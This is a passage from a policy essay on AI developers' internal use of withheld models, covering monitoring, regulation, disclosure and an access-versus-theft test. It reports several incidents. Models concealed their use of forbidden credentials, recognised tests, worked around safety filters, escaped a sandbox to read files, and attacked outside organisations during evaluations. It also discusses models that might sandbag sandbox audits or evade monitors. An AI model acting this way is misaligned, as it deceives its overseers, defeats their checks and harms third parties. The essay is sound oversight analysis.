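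Real use also avoids a problem that affects almost all testing, which is that the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Using signals from inside the model, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic calls data from internal use "inherently immune" to the problem, which is slightly too strong because a model can also mistake real work for a test. Even then, the record shows how the model behaves in real work, which is what the developer wants to know.

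Anthropic concedes that everyday use may be less diverse and less hostile than deliberate testing, so it may not reveal behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. One of its exercises shows how both methods can miss the same behaviour. Researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had been used in several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's audit missed this, although audits had succeeded in three earlier exercises. Monitoring detects the behaviour, but only once it occurs. Nothing in the way Anthropic's staff then worked would have triggered it, though a new tool with that sort of memory could suddenly have done so.

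Some tests fall between invented scenarios and general access. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic began letting its auditing model set up sessions on isolated computers, some with copies of the company's real code and a starting point taken from actual user sessions. This probably makes the tests more realistic, but Anthropic hasn't measured by how much. Good enough tests of this kind would weaken the case for giving a whole company access to an unproven model, but the experience with Mythos Preview suggests they weren't good enough in early 2026.

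### What else a running model provides

A working model can also help people outside the company. The thousands of flaws that the Project Glasswing partners reported are a direct benefit, provided people repair them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks. Its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer can't assume it knows what a new model can do just because it knows what it trained the model for.

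Tests can also show defenders which protections still work. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. This suggests that careful configuration made a difference, but it doesn't prove that such a sandbox is safe, because the testers warned that the model might have done better with more computing power.

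Like OpenAI, Anthropic increasingly uses a strong model, in this case Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. If the model deliberately overlooked a weakness, its report would make the sandbox look safer than it was. Anthropic acknowledges that it is assuming the model doesn't consistently do this.

Studying a withheld model may also improve safeguards for later models. Anthropic said in April that its findings about Mythos Preview would inform future models and the protections around them. In June, it credited Fable 5's new filters with making general release safe, and judged the cybersecurity filters extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Building a filter may not require the withheld model, because a weaker one can also learn to recognise a dangerous request. But testers need the stronger model behind the filter to see what a successful evasion would give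 an attacker.

A developer also needs a running model to find out why it misbehaved. After studying its incidents, Anthropic became fairly confident that Mythos Preview had been trying to complete tasks by unacceptable means and wasn't pursuing a hidden goal. Part of the evidence was the model's internal activity during the cover-ups, which researchers found to include patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. They couldn't have learned this from the transcripts alone. OpenAI has a similar question about the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would be much harder to answer with the model in sealed storage.

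Lessons from studying one model don't always carry over to the next. On tests of behaviour, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had spent months studying Mythos Preview's incidents. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 but was slightly worse overall than Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reported that its monitors had still caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or starting agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These results weaken the claim that studying a withheld model makes later models safer, but they strengthen the case for monitoring each new model in real use.

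Training a model on the incidents that monitors catch also carries a risk. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitors miss, and the monitoring data would look the same in both cases. Anthropic has no evidence that Mythos Preview learned to evade monitors in this way. But the early snapshot was already better than its predecessor at hiding side tasks, which is a good reason to keep studying the model's internal activity as well as its recorded behavior.

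### Research that doesn't need the withheld model

Plenty of safety research can use publicly available models. Anthropic's automated alignment study of August 2026 used Claude Opus 4.8, which was already publicly available. The monitors for Mythos Preview and the tools that summarised several hundred thousand of its training transcripts both ran on Opus 4.6. Anthropic also did much of its research on deliberately misaligned models with older, weaker versions of Claude, including Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.

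Researchers who want to know whether a method works at all can usually start with a released model. They can share it more freely, others can repeat the experiment, and a thief would gain much less by stealing a copy. If a developer justifies wide access to a withheld model by citing safety research in general, it is fair to ask which experiments need that model.

Some of this research can be done on older models. Anthropic found that small changes to its normal training did not readily turn Sonnet 4 into a coherently misaligned model, but warned that Mythos Preview is much more capable, which "significantly limits our confidence that these findings will generalize". An experiment on an older model also can't show what a new one does when someone gives it a day's work and little supervision. Researchers need the withheld model to study its own abilities and behaviour, and to check whether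 a method that worked on a weaker model still works.

The chance to learn about a model is a reason for internal use only when that use is monitored and recorded. Most of the people who ran Mythos Preview were trying to get their work done, and the safety findings were a by-product of monitoring them. Without monitoring, the company would still have had the productivity gains, but it would have learned only about failures that somebody happened to notice.

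### Harm caused by the tests

Testing a model can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The research prototype involved had been withheld from customers, but that did not protect Hugging Face. Anthropic's cyber evaluations also led to break-ins at real organisations. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted its external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

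In April, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It raised the rating to low in the system card for Mythos 5.1, because the incidents in the cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. Anthropic also reports in the card that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident it rated as low in severity.

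The developers learned something important from these failures, which is that their sandboxes had gaps and their models would use them. But the outside organisations affected hadn't agreed to take part. When Mythos Preview shut down evaluation jobs at Anthropic, it harmed the company that had chosen to run it, whereas a cyber evaluation that reaches a stranger's computers harms someone who made no such choice.

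Restricted study can be riskier than general internal use, even though it exposes the model to fewer people. A cybersecurity evaluation gives the model a reason to attack, often with its refusals removed, and relies on containment to prevent harm, whereas an employee asking for help with a program gives it no such reason. The developer can reduce the danger by cutting the test environment off from the internet, but the test is then less realistic, and the developer may learn less about how the model will behave in the real world.

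## What laws and company policies require for internal use

None of the laws discussed here required Anthropic to ask a regulator for permission before giving its staff access to Mythos Preview. California, New York and the European Union mostly leave that decision to the developer, but they require it to write down how it manages the risks, follow its own plan and report to the authorities. They differ in how much of this applies before the developer releases a model outside the company.

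### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its main duties on large developers. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own internal use of models. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, including protection against theft.

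Developers have to follow the framework they publish, but as Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for it, so a company that promises little can easily comply.

The law requires a developer to review its risk assessments and the adequacy of its precautions as part of any decision to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper (2026) object in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law doesn't define "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how heavily the company relies on the results. Opening Mythos Preview to staff across Anthropic surely qualifies, while the 24-hour review by a small group probably doesn't. A company could argue either way about whether 50 researchers working with a model for six months would count.

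California learns about internal use mainly from confidential summaries of the developer's risk assessments. Kwon and Casper call these summaries quarterly, but the law also allows "another reasonable schedule". The public sees less, because a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in this sense on 7 April, when its partners got access.

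For the six weeks before that date, the confidential summary was the only regular report to the state that covered the risks of using the model. If a developer reports every 13 weeks and starts using a model at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls due within the first six weeks is about 46%. The state may therefore first hear about a model from the developer's public announcement.

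### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions on frameworks, extensive internal use and confidential summaries are nearly identical to California's, and it also does not define "extensively". The table shows the main differences, as Kwon and Casper described them in January 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
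|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For staff who assess, manage or address critical safety risks | None |
| Geographic limit | None noted | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

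New York learns from registration which companies the law covers, but not which models they run. California has no register and has to identify the companies itself. Identifying them is probably the smaller problem, because very few companies can train models at this scale and most are famous. A regulator has much more trouble finding out about a model that a famous company hasn't mentioned.

California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves critical safety risks, so a programmer who happens to notice a colleague copying weights might not qualify.

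### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that sign it, but other frontier developers must still show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories send the European AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires it to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A report on a model like Mythos Preview would therefore have to mention that the model writes training data for other models. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe all the security protections in place and outline how the company intends to improve the model over the next six months. An appendix requires signatories to protect against insider threats, which include a model that copies out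 its own weights or sabotages the company's work.

The Code's strictest rule on internal use is Measure 4.2. A signatory may keep developing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale risks of the most capable models) to be acceptable. However, each signatory sets its own criteria for this, and Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs weaker precautions.

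Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the developer never releases the model, so it presumably covers the theft of a withheld model's weights.

### Whether the AI Act reaches a purely internal model

The AI Act doesn't state whether it applies to a model used only by its developer. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that it usually could apply. The argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let people use it.

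The Act covers any AI system that a provider puts into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A coding agent that Anthropic gave to staff in a European office would qualify. For general-purpose models, however, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, which sounds like selling them.

Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the EU AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Almost any practical internal use involves such a system, because a model without tools can't edit code or launch an experiment. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, since the Act would then cover a company's specialised internal systems but not its most capable and dangerous ones.

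The same recital contains one of the best arguments against this reading, though Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote. The duties for models don't apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that sells AI models could reasonably claim that using a model to draft internal memos isn't essential to its product, but it would find it hard to claim this about using one to train its next model.

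Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research, testing and development done before anyone puts the model or system into service. Anthropic's 24-hour review would probably fall under this exclusion, and OpenAI's retraining of the base of GPT-6.1 Astra might too. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research.

The Act does not define "scientific", so Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals, which distinguishes scientific research from product research by its scale and purpose. That test would exempt deliberately misaligned models that researchers train for controlled experiments, but not the use of a model to improve a company's training methods. The analogy has problems because some scientific research is large in scale, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made for purely scientific reasons may still be used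 in a product later.

The Act's reach also depends on whether people in the EU use the system or its output. Even if a developer kept a withheld model away from its European offices, sending them research that the model produced might bring the model under the Act.

Pistillo calls the question open but then concludes that the Act sets a "clear-cut rule" covering internal systems. The argument better supports calling the question open, because it relies on a recital and several terms that nobody has defined.

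Kwon and Casper largely accept the argument from Recital 97. But they also write that European regulators would mainly receive a high-level safety framework for internal-only systems, because a developer owes a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if using a model internally as part of a system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due too. A developer that wants to avoid describing its internal use and security under Measures 7.1 and 7.3 therefore has a strong reason to dispute Pistillo's reading.

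### What the companies' own policies add

The wording of company policies matters more under SB 53, since developers now have to follow the frameworks they publish. The policies treat internal use in different ways:

- Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes precautions for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. One of its thresholds is the ability to automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.
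- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 says that safeguards have to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it, and also misaligned models. OpenAI tests whether a model can speed up AI research.
- Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has a threshold for models with "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". Its security standard excludes the insiders best placed to take the weights.

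On theft by insiders, OpenAI's statement sounds stronger than Anthropic's, but it only sets an aim.

Google's and OpenAI's research thresholds depend on what a model can do. Giving the same model to another thousand employees doesn't cross them, even though it creates a thousand more logins that could be stolen. Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, so enforcing that policy would not have prevented a release.

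### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator who reads a summary can't tell whether it is accurate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Both commitments are voluntary.

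Earlier cases suggest that giving outsiders such access can be useful. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to compare internal use across companies. According to Pistillo, METR found that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

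These visits don't show how much access an embedded evaluator would have. Someone who could read access logs and talk to security staff could check far more than someone who could only prompt the model. That access would also make the evaluator an insider whose login a thief might target.

### Changes and models that regulators can't see

Laws modelled on product safety assume a company finishes a product, has it assessed and then sells it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models don't follow this sequence, because staff may fine-tune a model every day, connect it to new tools and make several variants of it without a release that would prompt a new assessment.

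California and New York let developers decide when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's Code requires an update when the developer has reason to believe that its earlier safety argument no longer holds, which is also left to the developer's judgement. Small changes can therefore add up unnoticed if a company compares each version only with the previous one. For example, if a company ignored any improvement below 5%, ten successive improvements of 4% would make the model 48% better by the same measure without triggering a disclosure. These percentages are invented, and real capabilities rarely fit on one scale.

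The next scheduled report should reveal such a change. However, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries.

Stronger inspection rights wouldn't solve this if regulators didn't know what to ask for. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the US Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its main penalty for not complying is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper observe that a developer could run a model internally for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, without the government finding out. Giving the government the weights would also create another copy that could be stolen.

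Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would target the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the use honestly. Another option is to start the duties once staff have used a set amount of computing power to run the model. This threshold would be easier to check and harder to evade, and it would also limit how long the model could run before its developer had to meet the security requirements. But it would treat a million harmless requests more strictly than a few dangerous ones.

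### Reports on means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want to fill the legal gaps with a standard report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. They ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It has to consider harm by the model and harm by insiders separately, covering means, motive and opportunity for each.

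An insider's means depend on how much the internal model adds to what they could do with public tools. The evidence includes tests of how much the model helps with weapons or hacking, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. Evidence on motive includes background checks, security violations and the number of people the company has flagged as a concern. Opportunity covers anything that might let an insider act without getting caught.

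The figures on opportunity are the most relevant to theft. Developers would report roughly how many employees and contractors can prompt the model, fine-tune it or access its weights, with a separate count for versions with fewer safety filters. They would also describe their logging and the results of simulated attacks by insiders with help from a foreign intelligence service. A regulator could then see whether ten people or 300 can access the weights, and whether the number is growing.

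Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, and think motive will matter most in the long run. This is plausible for a model, whose developer can train it to behave better, but less convincing for people. A company can vet its staff but can't retrain them, and a loyal employee may still give in to blackmail. For theft by insiders, limits on opportunity will probably remain the stronger evidence.

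A report would be due every three months, or within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined the previous safety case. Each report would cover the developer's riskiest internal models, including any that are more capable or less restricted than its public ones. Developers would also have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, which neither state law requires.

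### Four categories of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues sort what outsiders need to know into four categories. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, since companies publish system cards only when they release or announce a model. For each category, they discuss why a company might object and how it could still disclose something useful.

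| Category | Example of a disclosure | Possible harm | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones, and their share of internal computing | Competitors learn the company's strategy or speed up their own research | Publish later, or give proportions instead of exact amounts |
| Usage | Which tasks models do, and for how long without supervision | Competitors copy working methods, or the company gets bad publicity | Publish general uses and give the details to trusted outsiders |
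| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models and tests its safeguards | Attackers learn where the gaps are | Redact public versions and send full ones through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many people have access | Companies avoid looking for faults they would have to report | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

Because a full report would be a burden, they also choose four priorities: the behaviour that the company monitors and how it would respond, the capability gap between internal and public models, the safety measures in place, and how much of the training pipeline a human expert reviews. None of the four covers how many people can access the weights, so a regulator concerned mainly with theft would learn more from the access counts that Delaney and colleagues propose.

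### Whether the reports would help thieves and competitors

Delaney and colleagues would put the whole insider section in a confidential annex for regulators, because it would help a thief to know which group of staff can access the weights, what triggers an alarm and which attacks succeeded in the last security test. They compare the section to the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), which companies rarely publish. They also want developers to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

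Charnock and colleagues distinguish training methods from safeguards. Knowing how a company trains its models to behave well generally doesn't reveal a specific weakness, but knowing exactly how its monitors work might. The same reasoning applies to the number of people who can access the model's weights. A thief gains little from learning that 40 people have access, but much more from learning their names or when nobody is watching the alarms. Companies could therefore probably publish approximate totals.

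Competition is harder to deal with, because if a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, even just as a percentage, its rivals may do the same. In that case, Charnock and colleagues would keep the figure out of public reports and give it only to regulators or outsiders bound to secrecy. This protects the company, but the public loses one of the better signs that AI research is speeding up.

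Confidential reporting also creates a new target for foreign intelligence services, because the regulator would hold the security details of every frontier developer. Kwon and Casper accept that information could leak through a security breach or under transparency laws, and that a regulator would need secure facilities and expert staff. They answer that other industries manage similar demands. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before testing begins.

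The comparison with nuclear plants suggests that having inspectors read the most sensitive records at the company, instead of collecting copies, would reduce the danger. It would also help outsiders check what a developer reports, which Charnock and colleagues admit is hard to verify under their proposal. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written report can be used against them later, but that only deters a company that expects someone to check.

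## How much internal access to allow

The law mostly leaves each developer to decide how many people and agents may run a model it has withheld. People who have thought about this disagree, partly because they fear different things. Those who worry mainly about theft want few users, while those who worry about what a company could do with a powerful model in private may want many, including some outside the company.

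### From sealed storage to general use

Hardly anyone seems to argue publicly for sealing every withheld model, although OpenAI came close to sealing the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. The argument for sealing is that a model nobody runs can't misbehave and is the hardest kind to steal.

Some staff want to go further and stop training, while others believe the companies can fix the problem, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays the reporting by Mills. Stopping would remove the risk of theft for any model not yet trained. A footnote in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, argues that a model too dangerous for anyone to use may also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. The model can't persuade anyone unless someone runs it, so that risk doesn't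 apply to a model that nobody is allowed to run. But the company can lift that restriction whenever it wants, and a rival's launch could prompt it to.

Restricted study has clearer support, mostly as a stage before wider use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also advises them to forecast future models' capabilities and not to build models that their protections can't handle. Stix and colleagues want developers to check for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend) and write a system card before internal use begins, rather than waiting for a launch. Starting with a small group takes little effort and can catch the most obvious dangers, but it misses rare behaviour, as Anthropic's 24-hour review did.

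Anthropic's practice with Mythos Preview is the main example of general internal use under monitoring. In a passage that the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces, Anthropic explained that staff came to use the model broadly because it had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment". The best argument for this arrangement is that monitored use later revealed faults that the review hadn't.

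However, Anthropic's confidence depended partly on future work. It wrote in its risk update that keeping risks low would require faster progress on protections, and that it saw an achievable way to do this. By September, its risk rating had risen slightly.

General internal use can also harm people who never agreed to it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

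### Release before internal use

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes the fullest case for releasing a model to the public before its developer uses it for AI research, which reverses the usual order. The post proposes this for models that can nearly or fully automate such research. More generally, it tentatively advises companies not to delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

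The argument starts from a cycle in which a company uses a model in-house to build a more capable one, releases the new model, and then uses it to build the next. If one of these models eventually had both the ability and the desire to seize power, it would probably do so after release. But it would have got its goals earlier, from the research its predecessor did inside the company, so a safety check just before release may not be enough protection. If the predecessor was misaligned or served only a few people, the same could be true of its successor.

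According to the post, probably no one could stop the release at that late stage. The model might pretend to be safe or outmanoeuvre the people deciding, and competitors would be putting pressure on the company to launch. Even if the company decided against release, the model might escape, or a thief might take the weights and release them. Earlier public use would show more people what these models can do, give outside safety researchers better models to study and concentrate less power in one company. Kwon and Casper also describe external deployment as more visible than internal deployment.

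Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, took a similar view of Mythos Preview. He said keeping models for internal use was risky and urged Anthropic to release the model, even if it refused too many cyber requests or passed risky ones to a weaker model. Anthropic did something much like this in June with Fable 5. The release let outsiders see the model's general abilities, but they still couldn't judge its hacking skills by using it, because the filters hid most of them.

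Misuse is one of two serious objections to releasing first. The post accepts that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the near term. It says the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and that delay is probably harmful in the long run because society gets less practice with each new level of ability. It argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic had also rated catastrophic risk as low, but it placed more value on giving defenders a head start against cyberattacks that would be serious but not globally catastrophic. The thousands of flaws that partners found suggest that the head start was quite valuable.

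The other objection to release is that competitors could use the model for research and train their own models on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside, but says the benefits are probably larger. It suggests blocking use of the model for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do.

Releasing a new model first would also expose customers to its faults. Nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions. If the public had received those versions in February, some of the leaked files and misused credentials would have belonged to customers. According to the post, internal use may help a company assess its model, but it would be better for the first use to be in settings with less at stake than AI research. A company could do this without releasing the model, by giving it to staff who write ordinary business software before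 giving it to the research teams.

### A test for the next group of users

A developer doesn't have to choose one of these positions for good. It can admit users a group at a time, and compare what it would learn from the next group with the theft risk that the group would add. It should admit the group if

L > Δp × H

Here L is the value of what the developer would learn, Δp is the increase in the chance of theft, and H is the harm a theft would do, in the same units as L.

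Suppose that admitting a team of researchers would raise the chance of theft from 5% to 7%, and that a theft would do 100 units of harm. All numbers in this example are invented. The team adds 2 percentage points of risk, so the added expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. The developer should admit the team only if the team's findings would be worth more than 2 units. The calculation leaves out the original 5% because the developer runs that risk whether or not it admits the team.

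The table applies the test to four groups, with the harm from a theft set at 100 units for each. The last column gives the harm at which the answer would change, L divided by Δp.

| Group | Value of learning | Added chance of theft | Added expected harm | Admit? | Answer changes at a harm of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 testers | 10 | 0.5 points | 0.5 | Yes | 2,000 |
| 50 safety researchers | 4 | 1 point | 1 | Yes | 400 |
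| 200 engineers who can read the weights | 1.5 | 2 points | 2 | No | 75 |
| 2,000 staff who can only send prompts | 2.5 | 0.3 points | 0.3 | Yes | 833 |

The 2,000 staff pass despite being the largest group, because they never touch the weights, while the much smaller group of 200 engineers fails. The decision therefore depends on the kind of access as well as the number of people. The company might admit the engineers too if it moved them to a guarded interface. If they learned just as much that way and added only 0.1 points, the expected harm would fall from 2 units to 0.1.

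The test covers only theft of the weights. A fuller version would add the expected harm from the model's own mistakes and from unauthorised use, which might well reverse the answer for the 2,000 staff. The test also treats a 2% chance of losing 100 units as no worse than a certain loss of 2. Because theft is irreversible, a developer might reasonably require the learning to be worth, say, three times the expected harm. Access for the safety researchers would still pass, since the learning is worth 4 units and the requirement would be 3.

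### What nobody can measure well

All three inputs are hard to estimate, and L, the value of learning, is the hardest because the most useful discoveries are the ones nobody expected. In February 2026, Anthropic didn't know its staff would find that the model used forbidden credentials and sometimes hid what it had done. An estimate of L at that point would probably have been too low. For a model that taught staff nothing new, the estimate could as easily have been too high.

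Internal access certainly increases the chance of theft, but nobody has the data to work out by how much. Security staff can often tell which of two arrangements is safer. They have much less basis for saying that one adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of theft and the other adds 2.

The harm from a theft of the model depends on who steals it. *Quick thoughts about Mythos* quotes a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what would happen if Mythos Preview's weights were openly available. But a thief might not release the weights. A spy agency would probably keep its copy secret, so there would be fewer attackers, but they would be more skilled.

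The harm also falls over time, as software makers repair the flaws that a hacking model could exploit and as rivals release models with the same abilities. If it fell from 100 units to 50, the engineers in the table would add only 1 unit of expected harm and would pass the test. A company that refuses a group access in April may therefore have good reason to grant it in October.

The test can't give a precise answer, but it is useful in two ways. If two arrangements would teach the developer equally much, the developer should choose the one with the lower chance of theft, regardless of how much harm a theft would do. And when the inputs are uncertain, the developer needs to know only which side of the dividing line they fall on. For the 12 testers, the harm would have to be 20 times the assumed figure to change the answer. For the engineers with access to the weights, the answer would change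 if the harm were a quarter lower than assumed, so a company that admits them is relying on a guess.

The company deciding on access also wouldn't bear all of the harm from a theft. If a stolen model led to attacks on hospitals and banks, most of the loss would fall on others. Suppose that the company would bear only 10 of the 100 units of harm. Giving access to a group that raises the chance of theft by 2 percentage points then adds an expected loss of 0.2 units for the company, but 2 units for everyone together. If the group's work is worth 1 unit, the company would gain by granting access even though the total expected harm exceeds the benefit.

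AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that RAND's highest level of protection would be prohibitively expensive for any single company, and that companies have an incentive to race ahead while benefiting from security work that others pay for. This is a reason to let someone outside the company check its estimates, particularly of H.

### How the developer's aim changes the sum

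So far the test has counted only learning as a benefit, but most internal users of a model are trying to get work done. If R is the value of the faster research that a group would make possible, the condition becomes

L + R > Δp × H

R can be negative. A company that wants a lead over its rivals counts faster research as a benefit, but one that withheld a model to slow down AI development has to count it as a harm.

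Two companies could agree on every fact about security and still make opposite decisions about whether to give a group access. For example, a group's use of the model might teach the developer something worth 1 unit, while adding 2 units of expected harm from theft. It would also speed up research. A company seeking a lead might count that as a benefit of 3 units, so it gets 1 + 3 = 4, which is more than 2, and admits the group. A company trying to slow development would count it as a harm of 3 units, so it gets 1 − 3 = −2 and refuses. It would refuse even if theft were impossible, because −2 is already below zero.

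A company that wants to slow development should restrict particular uses as well as the number of users. It could let staff test the model and study its behaviour, but forbid them to use it to write training code or produce data for a successor. These uses can be hard to separate, because a tool that a safety team builds may be useful to everyone. Still, a company that lets its whole research staff use a withheld model can't claim that withholding it slows the research.

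Anthropic's aims were mixed. It withheld Mythos Preview out of concern about cyberattacks, which gave it no reason to see faster research as a harm. But by September Amodei was calling for the whole industry to pace its progress, and that same month Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development. Using Claude this way is compatible with Amodei's call if Anthropic thinks that a company in the lead can slow down later or persuade others to. In that case, R is positive only if the lead eventually results in more caution. If rivals respond by speeding up, R may be negative for a company that wants a slower race, even if each week's results are useful.

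This kind of use is growing fast. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed a hundredfold increase, over six months, in the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code. A share can grow that much only if it starts very small, so the figure is better evidence that use is growing than of how much OpenAI now depends on its models.

### The gap between internal and public models

When a company uses its best model in-house and sells an older one, its staff have a more capable model than the public does. METR's comparison across companies put internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays a report that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are now far more capable than the public ones. That report cites anonymous sources and gives no measurement, so it can't show how much the gap has grown since METR's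 comparison.

There are good reasons to expect internal use of withheld models to grow. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to help competitors. AI Frontiers cites an early case at Google, which gave its engineers an internal coding assistant trained on its proprietary data. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company uses its models to extend its lead.

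The gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to the public could widen even if the delay before release stayed the same. If a company always releases a model two months after it starts using it internally, and its research doubles in speed, the public falls as far behind as it would have in four months at the old speed. Measuring the gap in weeks therefore understates how much it grows when research is accelerating.

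A wider gap between the internal model and the public one makes theft more attractive. A thief content with an older model can wait for its release, then try to steal it or pay to use it. AI Frontiers argues that a country wanting to catch up with the leaders, and not just follow them closely, has to steal the internal model soon after training. If the gap is a year rather than two months, waiting for the release sets the thief back a year, during which the company may have used the model to build a better one. American export controls add to the temptation because they aim to keep rivals from getting the chips needed to train such a model.

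AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, though not their weights. As with the contractor's route to Mythos Preview, the weak point was someone outside the company.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps a model called Agent-2 from the public and uses it to speed up its own research. China, which has fallen behind, steals the model's weights early in 2027. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network traffic detects the unusual transfer, but the theft still succeeds, and the US government comes to see AI even more as an arms race.

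The theft in the story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely a real one is. The story does illustrate how the motives for withholding a model and stealing it are connected. OpenBrain withholds the model because it is useful for research, and China wants it for the same reason. China can't buy access, so theft is its quickest way to catch up.

*Beware delaying public deployment* draws a different lesson from a later part of the scenario, in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving. The public uses models that are months behind, and this gap in knowledge contributes to a lack of effective action. A secret lead can therefore be harmful even if nobody steals the model.

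Still, the gap between internal use and release has a use, as Project Glasswing showed. AI Frontiers calls it a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms can repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. *Beware delaying public deployment* also considers keeping the gap wide so that defenders stay ahead. It concludes that this would take great discipline and a lot of money, and that if the strategy later failed, a sudden jump in the capabilities of public models could catch society unprepared. A short gap that defenders use is easier to justify than a long one that mainly serves the company's research.

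A company can also narrow the gap by slowing its internal work. This carries less risk of theft than releasing a model, because only a release gives attackers new routes. It is also the option that competing companies are least likely to choose.

### Few users, few witnesses

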